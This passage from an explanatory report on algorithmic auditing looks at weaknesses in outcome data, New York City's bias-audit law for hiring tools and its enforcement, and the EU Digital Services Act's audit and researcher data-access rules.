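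Both welfare bodies had reasons for secrecy that an outsider could not easily test. Rotterdam had a duty to protect people whose files contained notes on their mental health and relationships. The Swedish agency feared that applicants would game the system, which is plausible if they could see the list of inputs but much less plausible if they could see only error rates by sex, since knowing those rates would not help anyone escape a check.

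### Mistakes in the outcome data

Even complete records may give a false picture of what happened. Rotterdam's training data came partly from random checks, but also from anonymous tips and from campaigns against particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Investigators find more offences where they look harder. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% of those the city chose at random. If the city had released the results of its investigations, an auditor might have compared them with the model's scores and concluded that the model was accurate, when the scores and the results both reflected the same earlier suspicions.

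Hospital records have a similar weakness. The 2026 sepsis validation counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as not having it, and the absence of an alert would be scored as correct. An alert may also lead a doctor to order the tests and drugs that define a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but found that recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version came in, which suggests that the second effect was small.

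Obermeyer and colleagues relied partly on diagnoses, which patients can receive only if they see a doctor. If Black patients get less care, some of their illnesses may never enter the records, so the true gap in health may be wider than the study found. Laboratory results help because they measure how severe a disease is without depending on a doctor's opinion, but they exist only for patients whose tests were ordered.

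In Sweden, the difficulty was how to define fraud. Case workers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of a random sample of applications, but they did not check whether the parents had meant to cheat. The agency classed every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, which covered nearly a quarter of the faulty applications. A threshold of four days would have covered just over 6% of them. The agency would not say why it had chosen two, and it used its fraud estimates to justify both its fraud controls and the secrecy around them.

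## New York City's hiring law: audits required by statute

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission an annual bias audit and publish a summary of the results. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial hiring systems. The city council passed it in late 2021, and after two delays the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

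New York City's law makes organisations that use hiring software responsible for having it audited, whereas the people who audited Facebook's adverts and Rotterdam's welfare model had to obtain the evidence themselves. The law is an early test of mandatory audits, which almost everyone who answered the 2022 field scan of auditors had wanted. So far, few employers have published an audit, and the published audits reveal little about whether the tools discriminate.

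### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to score, classify or rank people, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that last condition only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
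- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two companies rent the same program for scoring CVs. The first needs an audit because it counts the score as 60% of its decision and an interview as 40%, while the second doesn't need one because it counts them equally. Only the employer knows which formula it uses.

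DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, explains the law's other limits. The job must be at an office in the city, at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law also covers employment agencies in the city. It applies to screening at any stage, but only of people who have applied for a specific position. It therefore doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, nor the stage at which Facebook's advertising system influences who hears about a vacancy.

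Companies lobbied for a narrow definition of the hiring tools the law covers. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules from January 2023 and interviewed 16 people who worked under the law, most of them providers of audits or related services. Campaign groups had asked the city to delete the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry groups had asked.

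### Who audits and what the employer publishes

The employer must make sure the tool is audited, even if a software vendor built it and runs it. The city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over vendors based elsewhere. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, using data pooled from several customers. An employer can rely on that audit only if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time.

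Under DCWP's guidance, auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. These are still contracted audits, because employers choose and pay the auditor.

The employer must post a summary on its website, or link to one, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The summary must give the number of people whose sex or race the employer doesn't know, and the date the employer began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must notify candidates who live in the city. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability, but the employer doesn't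 have to offer everyone a human reviewer.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. A single violation that lasted a year could bring fines of up to $547,500 (365 × $1,500).

### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool advances people from different groups:

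selection rate of a group = people in the group whom the tool advanced ÷ people in the group whom it assessed

impact ratio of a group = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%. The impact ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 0.75.

American employment guidance has long used a threshold of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. A ratio below it suggests that a selection method may be discriminating and deserves investigation. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, since an employer can sometimes justify a lower ratio and can still face some claims with a higher one.

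Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.25, and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, including the city's own ban, which is enforced by a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights. The council reasoned that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and that employers would demand better software to avoid embarrassment.

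When a tool gives applicants a score instead of a pass or fail, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the sample's median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, the ratio among those selected is 0.02 ÷ 0.08, or 0.25, a disparity the required audit would not detect.

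### Searching 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant might. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both.

Neither figure is a good estimate for New York employers in general. The researchers drew their sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates and added some they already knew had published an audit, which pushes the share up. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants.

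The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have given its output too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have been unaware of the law, or may have paid for an audit and kept the result to themselves, which would be a breach. Others may have posted a report that the students didn't find. The public can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the rest are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

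The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if the law covered only 20 employers, but 6% if it covered 300.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them and two supplied an audit. The remaining company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, which is some evidence that the law changes what employers do. It doesn't show that the company's applicants are better off, because nobody has to audit the human reviewers who replace the software.

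### Why an employer might hide a bad result

After removing duplicates, Wright and colleagues had 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

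An employer with a low ratio has a good reason not to publish its audit, because the figure could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. A lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fine, and no federal rule prevents a published audit from being used against the employer. Its lawyers may therefore advise that breaking the city's law is safer.

The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but they knew of one case that suggested it. An employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories and later took it down. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer when the researchers asked.

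### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom worked for the ACLU, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to November 2024. The city has no central register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one kind of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

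Their findings include some clear breaches of the law and many weaknesses that the city's rules permit:

| What the researchers found | How common it was | Do the rules permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits | Yes |
| Sex or race unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits | Yes, if the summary gives the number |
| Invented or other test data instead of data on real applicants | 16% of reports | Yes, if there are too few real data |
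| No date when the employer began using the tool | 86% of audits | No |
| An impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits | No, though auditors interpret the definition differently |

The 53% is the share of audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8, while the earlier study counted individual ratios and found nine low ones out of 386. A single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, so the two figures don't show that the tools got worse. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and not by sex alone.

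Missing demographic data can change the result completely. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and the calculation leaves them out. In several audits they outnumbered the people it included. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have:

selected ÷ (assessed + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (assessed + x)

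Here x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Both limits assume that all of them belonged to the group in question. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it advanced them all.

If the tool in the earlier example had instead advanced 136 of the 800 women, their selection rate would be 17% and their impact ratio 0.85, which is above the threshold. But if another 200 applicants didn't state their sex, the women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 136 ÷ 1,000 to 336 ÷ 1,000. If the men's rate stayed at 20%, the women's impact ratio would be between 0.68 and 1.68.

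In the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%. Even so, a published ratio above 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool passes the four-fifths test.

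The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues examined, this removed a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

Some audits had little connection to the employers that posted them. One used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, so it couldn't show how the real tool treats people. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of tools from HireVue, whose earlier audit by ORCAA had drawn criticism, and the results seemed to come partly from the same analyses. Employers can legally share data, but if one advances the top half of applicants and another the top tenth, a pooled figure may not describe either company's hiring.

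Vendors and auditors nevertheless made broad claims about the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the great majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anyone.

### Getting data from employers and vendors

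The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had more trouble getting the data than doing the calculations, which they found easy. The law requires the employer to commission an audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no duty to hand them over. Vendors worried about disclosing trade secrets and sensitive personal information, and some employers had signed non-disclosure agreements that kept auditors from getting the data they needed. One auditor called vendor cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to complying with the law and described having to be aggressive to get the data. An auditor hired to meet a legal requirement could therefore have worse access than the researchers who studied the American hospital algorithm, because their hospital already held the scores.

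Clients could be just as difficult. One auditor compared the process to the stages of grief, with clients first insisting that they must have sent the wrong data. Some clients didn't record sex or ethnicity and so concluded that their tools could not be biased.

To fill the gaps, some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids this. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the American population is. If a tool advanced fewer women than men, labels made up this way could hide the difference.

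The rules also leave the choice of data largely to the auditor and the client. An employer can limit an audit to one region or period, and DCWP asks only that the summary explain why. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". They said they would never do this themselves. The interviews don't show how often other auditors do it.

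The auditors disagreed about independence too. Some helped clients prepare for an audit or advised them on how to reduce bias, and said this made the work more useful. Others thought an auditor should only assess, and pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Interviewees said a few employers had used their own staff for early audits because they thought another department counted as independent, which the city's guidance rules out.

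Several auditors still thought the law had done some good inside companies. They said that for some clients, the audit was the first time staff had a document describing their AI system and felt entitled to discuss how the company used it. These accounts come from people who sell audits, and the study did not check them with the clients.

### The state audits the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

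DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential breaches. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, says these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which would gain from stricter enforcement because it sells audits under this law. DCI also carried out the HireVue audits with the matching results. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, gives the same figures.

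The 32 companies came from lists that the Cornell and ACLU researchers had compiled rather than from a search by DCWP, so every company in the sample had already published an audit. The 17 potential breaches show that DCWP missed faults in documents it reviewed, but they can't be used to estimate how many other employers should have published an audit and didn't.

DCWP had written an enforcement workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. It did not use the workbook or consult the office when deciding whether these companies had broken the law.

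Instead, the department mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this system by phoning 311, the city's general helpline, and posing as complainants. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why.

A better helpline would solve only part of the problem. DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which applicants usually learn from the notice, if at all. An applicant whose employer illegally fails to send a notice may never find out that software was involved.

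### The city's response and 2026

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, technical help reviewing audits, and checks on whether employers repeat the audits every year. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

The proposals the department declined would have required it to look for violations itself. According to Timko and Schmidt, it would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential breaches that the Comptroller had found. The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because a department that relies on complaints, and loses most of them, would see little evidence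 however many employers broke the law.

The department has since gained resources and a more combative leader. Samuel Levine became commissioner in early 2026. As a federal official, he had rejected Facebook's legal excuse for shutting out the Ad Observatory researchers. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

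These changes make enforcement of the hiring law more likely, but the department's new rule proposals concern hidden fees and customer-service chatbots. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official web page on the law, still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The page named no employer penalised by the department, but it is a public guide, not a register of cases.

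### Poor enforcement or poor design

The Comptroller's findings suggest that the law might work if the city enforced it. Wright et al. and Groves et al. put more of the blame on the law's design, especially on letting employers decide whether they are covered.

Weak enforcement best explains the legal violations in the published audits. Most of the reports lacked a required date, which anyone reading them could have noticed. Employers also had little reason to fear a fine. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller found that such actions had been rare.

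Better enforcement could also uncover some of the employers that wrongly treat themselves as exempt. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP has this power and rarely uses it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could find out whether the law covers an employer by asking how much weight the employer gives a tool's score, although the public would still be unable to tell.

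However, an investigator who found that a company gave the score and the interview equal weight would have to close the case, because the company would be within the law even though its applicants would have no audit to read. Enforcement also can't fix weaknesses that the rules allow. An employer can comply fully with an audit based on pooled data, a median that it never uses as a cut-off, and a sample in which most people's race is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the problems they found to breaches of the rules.

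The law's design therefore seems to be the main reason the published audits are so uninformative. It is less clear why there are so few of them. Twenty-three employers told Consumer Reports they were exempt, which supports the design explanation, but they may have been wrong, and most employers never replied. DCWP could choose employers at random and demand records of how they use their tools, much as Sweden's random checks showed how often ordinary parents made mistakes. It could then estimate how many employers the law covers and how many of those ignore it.

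The researchers' proposed changes would remove much of the employer's discretion. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it, and putting all audit reports in one public repository. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and requiring auditors to calculate results for people who didn't state their race or sex.

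Wider coverage would require more employers to pay for audits, including some that barely use the scores. A public repository would make low ratios easier for opposing lawyers to find, which gives employers another reason to hide them unless the penalty for doing so rises. Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers at Nelson Mullins, note that since January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has both required notices about AI in employment decisions and prohibited its discriminatory use. In New York, DCWP checks whether an audit exists and refers discrimination complaints to the Commission on Human Rights.

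## The European Union's Digital Services Act: a legal right to platform data

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles outsiders to evidence that platforms could previously withhold. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37) and give researchers certain data (Article 40). About 25 services had come under these rules by September 2026, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

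The platform X has already received a large fine for violating researchers' right to study public posts. Researchers' right to internal data took effect in October 2025, but seven months later no researcher had received any.

### Research by permission: the 2020 election studies

Before the Act, academics could study a platform's internal data only if the company agreed. In the most ambitious project of this kind, which concerned the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics from several universities on experiments that changed what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw.

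The terms were generous to the academics. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, they chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor the findings, and it did not pay the lead academic authors, who had the final say over the text. But Meta and the research organisation NORC collected the data, as *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* explains, so the academics depended on Meta to tell them what its systems were doing.

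Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project throughout. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project should be a model for others, because it was "independence by permission". He discussed this phrase in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He also thought Meta's interests might have affected the order of publication. He said in the university's *Does social media polarize voters?* that Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first.

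A later dispute showed that the academics could miss changes to the algorithm they were studying. One experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, compared Facebook users who were given a chronological feed with users who kept the usual algorithm. The chronological group saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which made the algorithm look fairly harmless. In September 2024, Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues objected in a letter to *Science* that the algorithm had changed during the experiment. According to University College Dublin, Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures around the start of November 2020 to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news about the election.

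Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of the posts in Facebook's ordinary feed come from untrustworthy sources, against 9% in a chronological feed, so the ordinary algorithm is slightly worse. If emergency measures cut the ordinary feed's share to 7%, an experiment run at that time will find the ordinary algorithm better. The finding is correct for those weeks, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm that users have the rest of the time.

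Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner told the editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News. The study's researchers also published a reply. Nobody has shown that Meta intended to mislead the academics, who could have read the public announcements. But Meta knew what it had changed and when, and its partners had no independent way to check.

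### Yearly audits under Article 37

An audit under Article 37 examines whether a platform has met its obligations under the Act. These include assessing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children, and taking steps to reduce them. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a contracted audit, though the Act sets rules to limit conflicts of interest. The Act also requires the platform to give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises, and to answer questions. Auditors under New York's hiring law have no such rights against software vendors.

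The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must later publish the audit, but can remove confidential information first.

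Large accountancy firms did much of the first round of audits, published in late 2024. EY audited Meta and Google, and KPMG audited TikTok. Some audits went to smaller specialists such as Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia.

The third round was still coming out in December 2026. The clearest disagreement in it was between Pornhub and its auditor, FTI Consulting. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that such checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adult users' privacy. FTI rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

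So platforms that pay for an audit don't always get a favourable one, and the DSA makes it hard for them to hide a bad one. Unlike New York's employers, the platforms covered by these rules appear on a public list kept by the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, so a missing report is easy to notice. But Pornhub's second failure shows that an auditor can't force a platform to change. Only the Commission can do that, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

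Scott and Jahangir also warn that these documents measure companies against the Act's requirements and don't establish whether users are safe. The companies themselves write the risk assessments that auditors review, so a company can describe a risk in a way that suits it, and outsiders need data to challenge that description. In its 2026 assessment, for example, X accepts that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce. It discusses this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere, although it is under investigation over images produced by its own chatbot, Grok.

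### Two kinds of data under Article 40

Article 40 treats what anyone can see on a platform differently from what only the company can see:

| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph of Article 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Examples | Public posts, the number of likes | Records of what users saw, moderation decisions, results of product tests |
| Who qualifies | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without an institution | "Vetted researchers" affiliated with a research organisation |
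| Who decides | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Both routes are open only for research on systemic risks in the EU. This covers a wide range of research, including work on discrimination, because the Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk.

With internal data, auditors could look for the causes of the patterns they find. They could answer questions that earlier auditors of Facebook had to leave open, such as which predictions led to the gender gaps in who saw job adverts. The delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025, mentions data on recommendations, advert targeting and tests of new features as examples of what researchers might request.

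### One request for TikTok's data

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first to try. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, asked for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They wanted to know whether paid influencers and political live streams had unfairly promoted some candidates. The Commission had opened its own investigation into TikTok and election risks in December 2024.

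Some of the data they requested, such as all the posts with a given hashtag, was public but hard to collect through TikTok's faulty research tools. Other data was internal, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission's online portal opened. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator responsible for the Act. Researchers can apply to the one in their own country, and the team chose the Dutch regulator. But because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, the Dutch regulator could only give an opinion. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had to decide under Irish administrative law.

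The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026, after roughly the 80 working days that the delegated act allows. The Act sets seven conditions for a vetted researcher, and the team failed five:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a research organisation | Failed; the proof was not in an official language of the Irish regulator |
| Is independent of commercial interests | Failed; too little explanation |
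| Discloses who funds the research | Met |
| Can keep the data secure and confidential | Failed; not enough proof |
| Needs the data, for the period requested | Failed; not enough justification |
| Will use the data to study systemic risks or the measures against them | Met |
| Will publish the results free of charge | Failed; unclear what it would publish, given data protection |

The first failure is surprising, since the applicants worked full time at universities. The others are more serious. The team had reused security and data plans that satisfied research funders, but the regulator required more. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They conclude that an application is a legal procedure whose result a company may challenge in court, and that researchers should involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

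That advice is sensible, but it favours large universities and suggests that the procedure would be hard for the people who carried out many of the audits described earlier. A newsroom like Lighthouse Reports would struggle to qualify as a research organisation. For this reason, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, had asked the Commission to extend access to non-profits and investigative journalists.

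The applicants had more preparation than most. Two of them had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on the new procedure. But they applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants should find it easier to avoid the same mistakes.

### The platform's grounds for objecting

If Coimisiún na Meán had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" specifying the data the team could access. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that approval covers only the specified data and the research described in the application. Vetted researchers therefore can't use their status to browse a platform's systems for anything of interest.

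TikTok would then have had 15 days to ask for changes. A platform can do this only if it does not have the data, or if access may create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose another way to satisfy the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide, and the delegated act also provides for mediation.

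The main difference from the 2020 election studies is that a platform can object under the Act but the regulator decides, whereas Meta could veto a study design, if only for certain reasons. But the process is slow. Eighty working days and two periods of 15 days add up to nearly five months, even if nobody appeals, so a researcher who applied at the start of an election campaign would probably get the data after the vote.

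The regulator also decides how researchers may use the data. A platform might provide less sensitive material through an API, but researchers may have to analyse sensitive records in a secure processing environment, where they work on controlled computers and take away only the results. According to Mondaq, Ireland's regulator continues to supervise researchers after they get access and can end their access if they no longer meet the conditions.

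Platforms also have to document the data they supply. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a summary by the Croatian regulator HAKOM, lists change logs and descriptions of the data's structure among the requirements. This documentation could help prevent another dispute like the one over Facebook's emergency measures, but how much it helps depends on whether the logs cover changes to the algorithm as well as to the dataset.

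Secure access also creates a problem for researchers, who could not share the data with peer reviewers or anyone who wanted to repeat the analysis, as Goanta and Iamnitchi point out. Other researchers would need their own approved requests to check the finding. The manufacturer in the American hospital study was willing to repeat the analysis itself, but a platform criticised by an audit may be less willing to do so.

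### Almost fifty requests and no data

Researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data by 20 May 2026, and none had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). At least one request, the Dutch team's, had been refused. The official thought the process was improving as guidance became available and applicants helped one another.

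The day before, the Commission and several national regulators had met the platforms to prepare for the first requests, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). This suggests some applications were close to reaching the companies. The count was taken too early to show how platforms will respond, because a platform can object only after a regulator has approved a request.

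However, it is evidence about the regulators. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so Ireland's national authority handles most of the work. It must assess a research design, a security plan and a company's secrets for each application. Goanta and Iamnitchi worry that weak applications, including their own, will lengthen the queue for everyone.

### The fine on X

The Commission has enforced the right to public data more forcefully. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The rest was for X's blue checkmarks and its library of adverts.

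In January 2026 Republicans on the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released a redacted version of the Commission's decision, which they presented as proof of European censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the decision's section on researchers. Marsh and Seiling both work for projects that campaign for or study data access, and Marsh's employer, AlgorithmWatch, had tried and failed to get data from X. But their figures come from the Commission's decision, which drew partly on X's internal documents.

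For the first five months after the right took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Only three employees worked on the requests, all part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to answer but expected applicants to reply within two weeks. It often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

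X also interpreted the Act in ways that disqualified many applicants. It turned down people outside the EU and argued that research had to concern European risks "directly and exclusively". Suppose a researcher in the United States wants to collect posts about elections in twenty countries, five of them in the EU, to learn how foreign governments try to influence voters. X would have rejected the project because the researcher lives outside the EU, because the project includes non-EU countries, and because it concerns how people misuse X and not how X works.

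The Commission rejected all three arguments. The research must contribute to understanding risks in the EU, but the researcher can live elsewhere, and comparing European elections with others may improve the study. It also decided that a platform can't turn down applicants for public data solely because they aren't affiliated with an institution.

The Commission held that X's contractual ban on automated collection contradicts Article 40 when applied to eligible researchers. These researchers may scrape public data without asking first, because waiting for permission could cause the "undue delay" that the Act forbids. X can still detect and block a scraper, and the researcher then has to show that they meet the conditions. American courts have not gone this far, and an American auditor who scraped the same posts would have no comparable right to cite if X sued.

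In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's action plan to comply with the Act. X promised free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions and new terms that allow them to scrape, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had called the plan insufficient, chiefly because of how X proposed to audit its own compliance, but the Commission accepted it with some added clarifications. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, so nobody can yet say whether researchers' access has improved.

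X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, and a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). If X wins, researchers could lose the Commission's interpretation of Article 40 along with the fine, though the article itself would remain.

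### Meta and TikTok

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can answer it before any final decision. Meta said it disagreed with any suggestion that it had broken the law (RTÉ, *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*).

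Meta has since settled other parts of the case. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers' access, so more than a year after the preliminary findings, researchers had gained nothing definite from the case.

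### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Platforms have had good reason to be cautious about privacy since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and internal records can reveal what a person reads, watches and lingers over. In response to the October 2025 findings, TikTok argued that looser safeguards could put the DSA in conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and asked regulators to explain how to comply with both.

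For internal data, the Act addresses this through the security conditions that the Dutch team failed to meet. Goanta and Iamnitchi had the most reason to resent those conditions, but they defend them, writing that as citizens they would be disappointed if anyone could get such sensitive data without strict checks.

The privacy argument is much weaker for public posts. X cited data protection when it rejected researchers outside Europe, but the Commission replied that X was responsible for making any transfer of data comply with the GDPR. According to Marsh and Seiling, the access X offered researchers was equivalent to a product it sold to anyone for $5,000 or more a month. A paying customer seems no less of a threat to users' privacy than a university. Eligible researchers must still protect the personal data they collect, even if they scrape it.

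X also ended the free programme that Twitter had run for academics and steered rejected applicants towards its paid product. The Commission decided that charging researchers unlawfully restricts their access, particularly when a platform offers no alternative. Handling applications and serving data costs a company something, but X was already serving this data to customers. Most of what it stood to lose by giving researchers free access was the fees they would otherwise have paid, and few researchers could afford $60,000 a year.

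Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a regulator may not know enough to judge a platform's claim that data would reveal one. A company could fairly argue that a detailed description of its ranking system would help spammers as well as competitors. The Act accepts this as a reason to change a request, but its preamble says that a company's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that a research project needs. Secure environments also help, since researchers can study a system's effects there without taking away details of its design.

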